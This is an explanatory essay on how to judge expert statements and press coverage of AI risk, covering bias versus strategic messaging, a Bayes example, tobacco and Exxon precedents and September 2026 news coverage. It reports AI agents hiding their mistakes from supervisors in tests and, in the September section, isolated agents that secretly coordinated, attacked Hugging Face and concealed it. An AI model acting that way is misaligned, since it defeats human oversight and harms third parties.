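Comparing the studies OpenAI completed with those it released would provide better evidence. Suppose OpenAI finishes ten papers in a year, five favourable to AI and five unfavourable. If it publishes four of the favourable papers and one of the unfavourable ones, a reporter will find that 80 percent of its published papers are favourable, compared with 50 percent of those it completed, even though every published figure is correct. A list of the unpublished papers, with dates and reviewers' comments, would show whether the unfavourable ones had weaker methods. Only OpenAI and its staff are likely to have that list.

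The allegation is about jobs, and SB 53 would probably not have protected Cunningham, because unemployment is not the kind of catastrophe the law describes. If the account is correct, a company whose leaders have publicly warned about extinction was holding back research on a much more immediate harm.

### How to read one expert statement

In a hypothetical example, a newspaper report on a new AI model quotes a computer science professor as saying, "The biggest danger here is what this will do to entry-level jobs." A critic complains that the professor ignored loss of control. Six checks would help a reader decide whether the complaint is fair.

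1. **Field of expertise.** The professor's publications show whether she works on employment, AI safety or something else. If she designs computer vision systems, she can explain how the model works, but her views on jobs and on loss of control may both be those of a well-informed outsider. Expertise can also cover only part of a claim. Xing's training helps him judge whether AI could make a virus, but not whether it could deceive a laboratory worker.

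2. **Interest.** The reader should look for shares, consulting work, research grants and links to campaign groups. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers of the Palisade interviews to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. An interest is a reason to look for someone without it who agrees, and doesn't by itself make the statement wrong.

3. **Earlier statements.** If the professor signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, she knows of the danger, and ignorance can't explain her silence. If she has published a rebuttal, considered disagreement is likely. Two statements that seem inconsistent may also answer different questions. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives Hinton's estimate as about 50 percent, while NDTV quotes him as saying 10 percent, but the lower figure refers to AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade.

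4. **Audience.** Experts may speak differently to colleagues, legislators and the public. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, claimed that many executives and senior researchers soften their wording in the press to sound sensible. The professor's lectures and conference talks would show whether she does the same.

5. **The question.** If the reporter asked, "Which jobs are most at risk?", the professor's answer says nothing about her opinion of extinction. If the reporter asked, "What worries you most about this model?", her answer shows what she puts first but not what else worries her. Only a direct question about loss of control would make its absence from her answer telling. Newspapers often leave out the question, so the reader may need a recording or a transcript.

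6. **Choice or edit.** The professor may have talked for forty minutes, including ten on loss of control, before the reporter chose one sentence about jobs. She may have posted a longer version of her remarks, and a critic can also simply ask her what she said. If she did raise loss of control, the omission is the newspaper's, and the reason for it has to be sought there.

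## Telling bias, ignorance and strategic messaging apart

Suppose the professor did spend ten minutes on loss of control, and the newspaper printed only her sentence about jobs. The editor may have run out of room, thought the danger far-fetched, or wanted to protect an advertiser. To tell which, a reader has to work out what else would be true under each explanation and look for it.

In a hypothetical case, a newspaper reviews a new AI agent that books travel and pays bills. The company's safety document discloses that the agent sometimes hid its mistakes from its supervisors during tests, but the review doesn't mention this.

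### What each reason predicts

| Reason for the omission | Reviewer knew of the risk | After a correction, with ample space | Comparable risks | Different audiences | Private messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary limits | Perhaps | She includes it | She cuts them too when space is short | Depends on length and topic | Deadlines and word counts |
| Considered disagreement | Yes | She omits it or explains why it is minor | She omits them on the same grounds | Same opinion everywhere | Same opinion as in public |
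| Ignorance | No | She includes it | She omits those she hasn't heard of | Absent everywhere | No sign of it |
| Bias | Often | She tends to omit it or play it down | She treats them unequally | Usually the same tilt | Sincere reasons that favour one side |
| Strategic messaging | Yes | She omits it unless that becomes too costly | Unequal treatment that suits her aim | Changes with who is listening | The aim, or an instruction |

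These are tendencies, and people don't follow them consistently. Bias and considered disagreement are especially hard to separate because a biased reviewer usually believes she is exercising good judgment, so her account of her reasons will sound like considered disagreement.

### The five tests

As with the professor, the reviewer's earlier statements can rule out ignorance of the subject, but the reviewer may still have missed this finding if it was on page 140 of the document. Someone who knows the subject could still have any of the other four reasons, so this test does little to tell those reasons apart.

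A critic can then check whether the reviewer covers the finding once someone has pointed out the omission and the newspaper has room to correct it. If she describes it in a 3,000-word follow-up, lack of space or knowledge probably explains why the first review left it out. If she omits it again, both explanations become unlikely, but the test can't show whether the cause is disagreement, bias or strategy, since any of these could persist after a correction. The test also works only if the correction reached her, and an email to the newspaper's general address may not have.

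Someone who omits a risk on principle should apply the same principle elsewhere. If the reviewer says she leaves out dangers that have harmed nobody outside a laboratory, a critic can check whether she printed other untested claims, such as the company's forecast that the agent will save its users ten hours a week. If she did, she demands more evidence for harms than for benefits, which suggests bias or strategy. The critic should choose several pairs of claims to compare before reading her articles, because anyone can find one damaging pair afterwards. It is hard to decide which claims are comparable. Extinction and phone fraud, for example, differ so much in scale and in quality of evidence that unequal coverage of the two proves little.

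Considered disagreement should also stay much the same for every audience. If the reviewer leaves the hidden mistakes out of her newspaper article but warns her consultancy's clients about them, she is adjusting her message. The reason may be innocent, since a bank that plans to use the agent needs more detail than a holidaymaker. A fair comparison therefore keeps the subject and length as similar as possible. Changes that follow funding are harder to interpret, because a sponsor can affect coverage through the choice of reporter, as the dispute over journalism fellowships showed, without anyone deciding to omit anything. Timing can help to separate bias from strategy. If a company says nothing about a flaw until the day after it sells shares and then discloses it in full, habit is unlikely to explain the earlier silence.

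A single document can show that an omission was strategic if it states the aim, such as a message telling the reviewer to drop the test result because the company is about to sponsor the newspaper's conference. "Cut the testing paragraph" would not be enough, since an editor short of space could write the same words. Even a document that states the aim may be a rejected draft or one junior employee's opinion. Not finding such a document is weak evidence that the omission was innocent, because newspapers and companies rarely release their internal messages.

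### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how far each finding should change a reader's mind. The likelihood of a finding is the probability of seeing it if a given reason is the true one. The reader multiplies each reason's starting probability by the likelihood, then divides by the total for all five reasons:

probability of a reason given the evidence = (starting probability × likelihood) / (sum of these products for all five reasons)

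All the numbers in this example are hypothetical. The reviewer had previously reported on agents that hide their mistakes. The newspaper published a correction, and her long follow-up left the risk out again.

| Reason | Starting probability | Likelihood of the earlier report | Likelihood of the repeated omission | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary limits | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0120 | 15% |
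| Considered disagreement | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0225 | 28% |
| Ignorance | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0010 | 1% |
| Bias | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0300 | 37% |
| Strategic messaging | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0160 | 20% |

The products add up to 0.0815. Dividing each product by that total gives the last column, which adds up to 101 percent because of rounding. Of the findings, the earlier report lowers the probability of ignorance most, from 20 to 4 percent by itself. The repeated omission then lowers the probability of ordinary limits most. The probability of strategy has risen fourfold, but strategy is still less likely than bias or disagreement.

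After both findings, bias is still four-thirds as likely as considered disagreement, the same ratio as at the start, because each finding was equally probable under the two reasons. A critic who kept collecting evidence of the same kind would become more certain that the reviewer had space and knowledge, but would learn nothing about whether her judgment was fair. Comparing her treatment of similar risks could help. If unequal treatment had a probability of 0.6 under bias and 0.2 under disagreement, finding it would make bias four times as likely as disagreement.

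Now suppose someone leaks an internal instruction to omit the risk. The likelihood of such a leak is 0.2 under strategy and 0.002 under every other reason, where it would have to be a forgery or a misunderstanding. The product is 0.0160 × 0.2 = 0.0032 for strategy and 0.0655 × 0.002 = 0.000131 for the other reasons combined. The probability of strategy is now 0.0032 / (0.0032 + 0.000131), or 96 percent.

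That result depends partly on the reader's starting estimate. Someone who first gave strategy a 1 percent chance, and raised the other explanations in proportion, would reach 4 percent after two findings and 82 percent after the leak. Searching for an instruction and finding none would lower the 20 percent in the table only to about 16, because most strategies would leave no document for outsiders to find.

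Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the findings are independent once the reason is fixed, and in newsrooms they often aren't. The follow-up might reuse paragraphs from the first review, or the same editor might have trimmed both. An omission that follows automatically from an earlier one adds no information, so ten articles copied from one original count as one piece of evidence. If the second omission arose this way, the probability of strategy should stay at 8 percent, its value after the first omission alone.

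### What proof of strategy looks like

Researchers have studied tobacco companies' internal documents since the mid-1990s, so they don't have to infer motives from public statements alone. In 1954 the heads of the largest American tobacco companies and John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded the executives to fund science and use it to create doubt about the link between smoking and disease.

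According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 1989 planning document written for a large company based in Britain shows that tobacco companies knew voluntary agreements on marketing and labelling were ineffective. They promoted the agreements anyway, to head off binding rules and gain access to governments. The document establishes both what the companies knew and why they promoted the agreements, which a count of their public statements could not do.

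Internal documents can also complicate a charge of strategic messaging. Philip Morris publicly denied for years that smoking was addictive, and argued in 1994 that it couldn't be because it doesn't intoxicate. But *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* describes a 1995 slide deck in which the company's scientists doubted that nicotine was the only thing that kept people smoking. Some of the company's disagreement with regulators was apparently sincere. *The science of spin* reserves "manufactured doubt" for deliberate misrepresentation of knowable facts, so a scientist's honest doubt about nicotine wouldn't qualify.

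The case of the oil company Exxon can be tested with numbers. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) collects every known global temperature forecast that scientists at Exxon, and later ExxonMobil, reported between 1977 and 2003. It compares these 16 forecasts, from 12 documents, with the temperatures that followed. Ten of the 16, or 63 percent, matched within the margin of error. Counting each graph or table only once gives 10 out of 12, or 83 percent.

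Accuracy in hindsight doesn't prove knowledge, because a manager in 1985 couldn't tell which forecasts would come true. The study's comparison with outside scientists is better evidence. The company's forecasts averaged 0.20 °C of warming per decade, and 18 forecasts by academic and government scientists averaged 0.19 °C. The margins of error were also similar, at 21 percent for the company and 16 percent for the outside scientists. In reports from 1979 to 1985, the company's scientists estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000. In 2004 ExxonMobil was still telling the public that uncertainty limited any judgment about the human role in warming.

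Supran and colleagues use a different document to show intent, a 1988 internal memo in which the company's public position is to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science.

The forecasts show what the company knew. An earlier study, *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017), coded 187 documents to test whether the company's message changed with its audience. Among those that took a position, 80 percent of internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and human-caused. Only 12 percent of the company's paid opinion-style advertisements in the New York Times did so, while 81 percent expressed doubt. The advertisements also omitted a risk in the sense used here. None mentioned stranded assets, meaning oil and gas that climate policy might make worthless, although 24 other documents discussed them.

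The 80 percent figure depends on Supran and Oreskes' decision to treat doubt about the human role as reasonable until the end of 1995, when the IPCC first recognized that role. If that earlier doubt is counted, only 17 percent of the internal documents simply acknowledge human-caused warming, while 61 percent both acknowledge and doubt it. The company's private discussion was therefore mixed, and its advertisements presented mainly the doubt.

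The comparison also partly involves two companies, since Exxon and Mobil merged only in 1999. Nine of the 21 doubtful advertisements appeared in 1997, when Mobil was paying for them, while Exxon wrote most of the internal documents. This weakens the claim that one company contradicted itself in the 1990s, but not the evidence about ExxonMobil's statements after the merger. ExxonMobil denies suppressing climate research and points to its many scientific publications. Vijay Swarup of ExxonMobil disputed the 2017 study in a published comment, which Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*.

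The researchers have interests too. Supran and colleagues received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund for the 2023 study, and two of them have helped as experts in lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell oil shares. But the internal documents are public, so readers don't have to trust the researchers.

### Whether warnings of extinction are marketing

Some critics accuse AI companies of promoting a distant danger, whereas tobacco companies denied a present one. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organization that reports on automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that executives point to a future catastrophe to make present harms look small and to suggest that only they can control the technology.

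The charge that executives' warnings are strategic messaging could mean that they don't believe the warnings, or that they believe them and repeat them because they are useful. The first version is stronger, since only disbelief would make the warnings dishonest.

Kayser-Bril is right that the behaviour is unusual. He notes that nuclear power companies have always minimized the risk of disaster. By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Someone who makes such an unusual statement could as easily be expressing an unusual belief as following an unusual strategy.

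His main evidence of bad faith is an open letter from March 2023, in which Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models. None of them observed it. Musk is the best example, because he set up xAI that same month. But the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't sign, so the letter isn't evidence that they were insincere. The signatories also asked all laboratories to stop together, so one who carried on when the others did may still have been sincere.

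Companies also had a financial motive, because the European Union was negotiating its AI Act and rules on present harms threatened their profits. Yet between the original 2021 proposal and the 2024 law, the Act gained duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. If companies meant their warnings to reduce regulation, the warnings did not prevent these duties. Kayser-Bril notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in September 2023, praised voluntary rules moments later, and pushed to weaken the Act within months. But the Commission's main proposal to loosen the Act came only in November 2025, so the connection between the warning and the loosening looks weaker.

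Two of Kayser-Bril's supporting examples are doubtful. He writes that government documents from a few years ago, such as American ones from 2016, never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. But a White House report from October 2016, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, mentioned the possibility that superintelligent machines could cause human extinction, though it concluded that such concerns should have little effect on current policy. He also says that Musk successfully promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to derail a high-speed railway in California, but construction of the railway began in 2015. Even if he is right about Musk's motive, it would be weak evidence of other executives' motives.

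Kayser-Bril cites no internal documents and thinks a secret agreement between the companies is unlikely. He believes executives probably saw that the story was powerful and kept telling it. That is plausible, but he infers their intention from the benefit to their companies, and a company can also benefit from a warning that its leaders believe and would have given anyway.

### What "criti-hype" means

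Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in 2021. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) explains it as criticism that needs and feeds the hype about the technology it attacks. A columnist engages in criti-hype if she accepts a company's boast that its chatbot can persuade anyone of anything and then writes an alarmed column about mass manipulation. She may be sincere and have nothing to sell, so criti-hype in this sense doesn't have to be strategic.

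Later writers have applied the word "criti-hype" to sellers. The page for a podcast with Vinsel, Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, uses it for people who warn of ruin while selling something. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, defines it as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". That definition includes the motive, so anyone who calls a warning criti-hype in this sense assumes the motive they need to prove. Jones accepts that rogue AI that builds biological weapons or attacks vital infrastructure would be a serious risk. He objects to exaggeration and to journalists who repeat round numbers without asking for evidence.

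Academic critics use the related phrase "wishful worries" for imagined threats that overshadow urgent ones. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) applies the phrase to existential risk and argues that hype about AGI redirects attention and resources, consolidates control and reinforces calls for unregulated progress. The last claim fits poorly with some of the people the paper names, such as Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

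### How good the replies are

One reply is that the concern is older than the companies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI repeatedly improves itself, to the mathematician Irving John Good in 1965. Altman published his remark about the greatest threat in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) notes that Musk gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial, two years before critics first accused him of using the risk as a tactic.

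This refutes the idea that companies invented the danger to sell their products, but they may still use it for that purpose. Hill's committee similarly sought out sceptics who already doubted smoking research and publicised their views.

Independent scientists share the concern. Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and people from civil society signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and that many of them don't have the executives' financial interests. Bengio, for example, is a scientist who warns of catastrophe and doesn't run one of these companies. Agreement from independent people makes the warnings more credible, but it can't show why an executive repeats them.

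*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) counters that well-meaning academics can unintentionally promote corporate interests when they talk about existential risk. This may be true, but it makes the marketing theory hard to test. If a company's warning is marketing and a critic's warning is accidental marketing, no warning could count as evidence against the theory.

The last reply is that warnings invite regulation, which makes them a strange way to sell a product. "Views on AI aren't binary" collects the critics' answer, which is that warning of extinction can make companies' technology look powerful, attract investment and give them influence over the rules. It can also let them appear to support regulation while avoiding it for products that pose no such danger. The argument then depends on which rules the companies support. A law that applies only to imaginary future systems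 costs them nothing today, whereas liability for catastrophes could cost them a great deal. Fortune reported in April 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were in conflict over an Illinois attempt to deal with that liability. Leaders of both companies had signed the extinction statement, so it is misleading to treat "the AI industry" as having one strategy.

There is also no good evidence that the warnings attracted the investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues argue that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the increased concern. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on this risk, but the argument about ChatGPT doesn't depend on his employer.

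The companies also make this accusation against each other. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports Altman's complaint about a model that Anthropic described as extremely good at breaking through computer security. Altman runs a competitor, OpenAI, which later gave its own Astra the Critical rating for similar abilities. A claim about what a current model can do is easier to settle than a claim about extinction, because outsiders can test the model. If the tests confirm the danger, the warning was true, whether or not it also helped sales.

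Private messages would be the best evidence about sincerity. In the oil and tobacco cases, what executives read in private contradicted what the companies told the public. The little that has come out about OpenAI suggests that its private and public views matched. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should get there first. This suggests that he took the prospect seriously before he had a product to promote. But this is a single email, made public during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI's public relations staff chose their words in 2023.

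### Whether companies play the risks down

The same tests apply to the opposite accusation. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgment of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 percent acknowledged none. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15 percent that of misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend.

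Developers of such models can hardly be unaware of misalignment, so ignorance is a poor explanation for why they give it much less attention than discrimination. The purpose of company reports could explain much of this gap without any strategic messaging. These reports often list things that could cost shareholders money, and discrimination already leads to lawsuits far more often than misalignment does. Some developers may also sincerely think that misalignment is unlikely to matter soon.

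The wider pattern doesn't fit a simple cover-up either. Companies rarely made the embarrassing admission that competition might lead them to neglect safety. But they often acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks, which experts rank among the most severe risks. They also acknowledged discrimination, which can be just as embarrassing.

The researchers emailed the 178 companies for which they had contact information, inviting them to point out mistakes or missing documents. The emails got through to 173, and 16 responded. This is a weak form of the correction test, because a company that didn't respond may have had nothing to add, or the email may never have reached anyone responsible.

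More importantly, the sample leaves out developers that weren't publicly traded, including OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders signed the extinction statement. The two accusations may therefore both be partly true, because they concern different companies.

They may also concern different documents. Several leading developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage serious risks from their most advanced models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most of these frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and AI that acts autonomously, and only a minority cover harms such as large-scale discrimination. Someone who read only the frameworks might conclude that AI companies exaggerate catastrophe and neglect present harms, while someone who read the documents in Saeri and colleagues' sample might conclude the reverse. The documents have different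 purposes, so the contrast alone doesn't show that anyone is adjusting the message to deceive.

A fairer audience test would compare what one company says about one risk, in the same months, to investors, customers, regulators and its own staff. A partial example comes from June 2023, when TIME reported that OpenAI had privately urged European officials the year before not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk by default, while Altman was publicly calling for AI regulation. Both positions are consistent with believing that GPT-3 was fairly harmless and that a future superintelligence could be deadly. An internal forecast that GPT-3 would cause serious harm would be much stronger evidence of deception than this contrast.

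OpenAI's disputed economic research is another possible case of playing risks down, though it concerns jobs and still lacks a document that shows intent.

If companies exaggerate the dangers of AI for effect, their staff should sound calmer in private than their executives do in public, whereas if companies hide the dangers, their staff should sound more worried. Newspapers that obtain internal messages should therefore publish enough of them to show the usual tone, since a handful of alarming sentences could come from either kind of company.

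### Mixed motives and wilful ignorance

In the worked example, each omission had one reason, but people often have several. A reviewer may doubt that an AI agent's hidden mistakes matter, be short of space and also like the company. An executive may fear extinction, want to warn people and enjoy the attention the warning brings. There may be no single real motive, so it is more useful to ask whether the person would have acted differently without one of them. If the reviewer also omits such findings when she writes about companies she dislikes, her liking for this one probably wasn't decisive.

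Organizations mix motives even more easily than individuals do. A safety researcher may write a warning because she believes it, and a colleague in marketing may put it at the top of the press release because it makes the product sound powerful. Readers see only the press release, which combines her sincere motive with her colleague's strategic one.

The usual explanation for why people build something they call deadly is a collective action problem, in which each would prefer that everyone stop but gains nothing by stopping alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes the AI race this way, and notes that Musk has said he is taking part because he believes it would happen without him. The explanation is coherent, but it is also convenient for Musk, who may have wanted to take part anyway.

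If an AI executive says he is racing only because his competitors are, his response to a rule that binds every company could help show whether he means it. Someone in that position should welcome such a rule, because it removes the reason to race. His explanation becomes hard to believe if he opposes every such rule that is proposed. Supporting one is weaker evidence that he is sincere, because a costly rule may hurt his smaller competitors more than it hurts him.

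Wilful ignorance means avoiding a fact so that one can truthfully deny knowing it. Suppose a company's engineers propose testing whether a chatbot can help someone make a pathogen. A manager cancels the test because the company would have to publish any bad result. At the launch, she tells reporters that the company has no evidence of such a danger. Her statement is accurate, and a critic who asked only whether she knew of the danger would attribute the omission to ignorance.

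A manager who chooses not to learn the answer to a question because of what she wants to be able to tell the public is engaged in strategic messaging, even though she really doesn't know the answer. Her case differs from that of ExxonMobil, which Supran and colleagues found had professed uncertainty about a question its own scientists had answered. Evidence of deliberate ignorance could include a refused briefing, a cancelled study or an instruction not to put something in writing.

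A missing test doesn't by itself show that a company was wilfully ignorant, because companies can't test for everything. A critic should find out whether the company paid for equally expensive tests that were less likely to embarrass it and, if a manager cancelled the missing test, what reason she gave. Reporters can be wilfully ignorant too. If an editor tells a reviewer not to open a safety document because it would complicate a cheerful article, the reviewer can truthfully say afterwards that she never saw the findings in it.

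## Applying the checks to the news coverage of September 2026

In the second week of September 2026, a warning that AI could kill everyone went from a resignation post on X to the top of the American evening news. Some critics accused the press of spreading panic, and others of repeating AI companies' exaggerations or telling readers too little to judge the claims. People who take the danger seriously had complained for years that newspapers neglected it.

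### How a resignation became the top story

The warning came after a summer of security failures. In July, OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another during a test found a way to communicate and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. In late August, reports by OpenAI and outside investigators showed that the attack had been much larger than it first seemed. The agents had built their own message boards, planned the break-in there and tried to hide what they had done. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* attributes the attack to a swarm of 1,200 agents, but METR, one of the investigators, found that about 1,200 had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack.

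On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". His post had more than 25 million views within days, according to Science and Culture Today.

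Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, supported him the next day and gave an estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that evening that the estimate was "not unreasonable". The presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Эксперты оценили способность ИИ действительно уничтожить человечество* (2026), a Russian summary of a Guardian article, quotes his warning that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of bots could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the call to slow down. The National Memo reported that Altman also postponed OpenAI's stock market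 listing until 2027.

President Trump responded on 14 September with six social media posts, according to Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax*. He called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and compared it to warnings about global warming. Salon's *“Hoax”: Trump dismisses AI concerns among bipartisan calls for regulation* (2026) also quotes him saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

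The story also spread to television, where Coxon appeared on CNN, Fox News and MS NOW. CNN's Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he honestly believed AI could kill all humans. Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but that the chance of things going wrong was not that high. The exchange appears in Formosa Deportiva's *Las advertencias de extinción de la IA dominan los titulares*, a Spanish repost of a Fox News media column.

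### What the critics said

In *BROADCAST BIAS*, another Fox News column, Graham (2026) accuses the television networks of trying to frighten viewers with forecasts instead of reporting facts. One of his examples is Savannah Guthrie, who opened NBC's Today on 14 September with the words "Doomsday warning!" In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, Bonilla (2026) makes a similar complaint for NewsBusters, a conservative media watchdog, but praises CBS for letting viewers decide for themselves.

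Karl Bode, Philip Ball and Gary Marcus think reporters trusted people in the industry too much. Bode emphasizes that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and offered no evidence. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but complains that no one seemed curious about how Hubinger arrived at his number. Marcus publicly told Cooper that AI would not kill all humans by 2030 and that constant attention to such fantasies had made matters worse.

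Bode's criticism is partly misdirected. He accuses the press of telling people that software had gained human-level awareness, but neither Coxon's nor Hubinger's warning depends on AI being conscious. Coxon had also worked at OpenAI, so he had more than four months' experience of leading laboratories. Bode claimed on 24 September that nobody was slowing down, but this looked too strong within days, when OpenAI dropped its plan to release its next model. Safety tests, rather than press coverage, may have prompted that decision.

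Linehan (2026) argues in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that coverage leaves people "uncomfortably short on answers". A reader makes the same complaint in *Your AI doomsday questions answered*, a question-and-answer article that Formosa Deportiva reposted without a byline. The reader had seen many reports that AI could kill people but still didn't know how this could happen in practice, and found the whole thing too vague to take seriously.

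The press faced accusations of neglecting AI risks before the September coverage. Well before Coxon resigned, Shakeel Hashim accused most journalists of scoffing at the prospect of human-level AI.

### Choosing a standard for each charge

The natural test of the charge of panic is whether the story was newsworthy. Prospect points out that Coxon's claims were not new, since Nick Bostrom published a book about the danger in 2014, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published another in 2025. Hubinger's opinion was hardly news to specialists, but many viewers had probably never heard someone who still worked at a leading AI company say that its technology might kill them.

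The events around the opinion were new to specialists as well. Hundreds of AI agents had carried out a coordinated attack, the heads of competing companies had called for a slowdown, and the president had rejected it. Any of these events could justify a lead story, but they did not make the 10 percent figure more reliable.

The other complaints about the September coverage require a different standard, which is whether it gave readers the information they need to judge a frightening claim. A good report would give the source of any probability, explain how the disaster could happen, quote an expert who disagrees, mention harms that AI already causes and disclose relevant interests. A newspaper can do all of this over two weeks of coverage, though not in one short report.

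For the charge of neglect, the standard is an official assessment, and the relevant articles are those from before 8 September.

### No count of the coverage

Nobody appears to have published a count of the September coverage. The Fox News column reposted by Formosa Deportiva mentions the large number of stories but doesn't give a figure. Bonilla compares three networks' evening programmes, and Graham quotes striking lines.

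ABC, CBS and NBC each have a morning and an evening news programme, which makes 30 weekday broadcasts a week. A critic who watched all of them could fill a column with alarming lines from three, even if the other 27 were not alarming, so quotations can't replace a count. To test Graham's charge, a researcher would need transcripts of all 30, the number of minutes each spent on extinction, and a record of whether the presenter endorsed or questioned the claim.

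Even without a count, the evidence is enough to reject the claim that the press ignored the danger until September. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian version of a New York Times essay, notes that Coxon was far from the first to give such a warning, and that an essay by the entrepreneur Matt Shumer had gone viral about six months earlier. Around that time, Kurtz was writing for Fox News about the media's sudden alarm over AI. By the day Coxon resigned, The Blaze (2026) had published a column accusing the New York Times of an apocalyptic tone.

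These examples don't refute the weaker charge that coverage is sporadic. A newspaper that covers extinction heavily for two weeks in February and then hardly mentions it until September hasn't ignored the danger, but its readers could easily miss the coverage.

### Who spoke, and about what

Many of the people who prompted the coverage worked for AI companies or had done so. Coxon had just left one, Hubinger worked for one, and Amodei, Altman and Musk each ran one. In the American newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied, articles that quoted only sources with a stake in AI mostly stressed its benefits. In September 2026, however, such sources gave some of the gravest warnings, so a reporter who quoted only them might have made AI seem more dangerous than independent experts thought it was.

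Not all independent people disagreed with them. Hinton left Google in 2023, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". But according to Prospect, the linguist Emily Bender complained that the press accepted what people in the industry said while ignoring critics or confining them to the "sceptics box".

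The choice of expert matters most when a claim can be checked. Amodei's warning about the internet is much more specific than a warning of extinction, and computer security researchers can assess it. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told the Guardian that the internet is too varied for one swarm of bots to persist everywhere, and that traffic tends to route around damage. Marcus doubted that anyone could disable or control Cloudflare, Google or Amazon's cloud service for long without a government's involvement.

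Marcus also cited a finding by the British government's AI Security Institute that Anthropic's model Mythos could attack only small, weakly defended systems on its own. That finding is weak evidence about the following year, because OpenAI had already given a newer model, Astra, its Critical rating for cybersecurity. Woodward's argument is stronger because it relies on the structure of the internet rather than the limits of one model.

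NBC asked a less suitable person to judge the danger. Guthrie asked Josh Tyrangiel of The Atlantic how worried people should be, and he answered, "Extremely worried." A journalist can explain the attack on Hugging Face well, but viewers had no particular reason to rely on his opinion about human extinction.

### How one number changed as it spread

Hubinger's sentence gave a number and a time period, and indicated that it was his own opinion. Coxon's gave a date but no number, and described what other people believed. Some reports mixed the two statements.

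The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) combined statements by Hubinger and Coxon into a single forecast, a chance of more than 10 percent that AI would kill everyone before the 2030 World Cup, and attributed it to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic. The number was Hubinger's and applied to the decade ending in September 2036, while the whistleblower and the 2030 date came from Coxon's announcement.

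A rough calculation shows how much the earlier date matters. If the risk over ten years is 10 percent and is the same every year, then:

chance within t years = 1 − 0.9^(t/10)

At a steady yearly risk, a 10 percent chance over ten years implies a chance of 1 − 0.9^0.375, or about 4 percent, by the World Cup, which was about 3.75 years away. For the chance by the World Cup to reach 10 percent, the ten-year risk would have to be nearly 25 percent. Hubinger said "more than 10 percent" and may expect the danger to grow over time, so 4 percent is not an estimate of his opinion. The calculation shows only that a reporter can't apply a ten-year figure unchanged to a shorter period.

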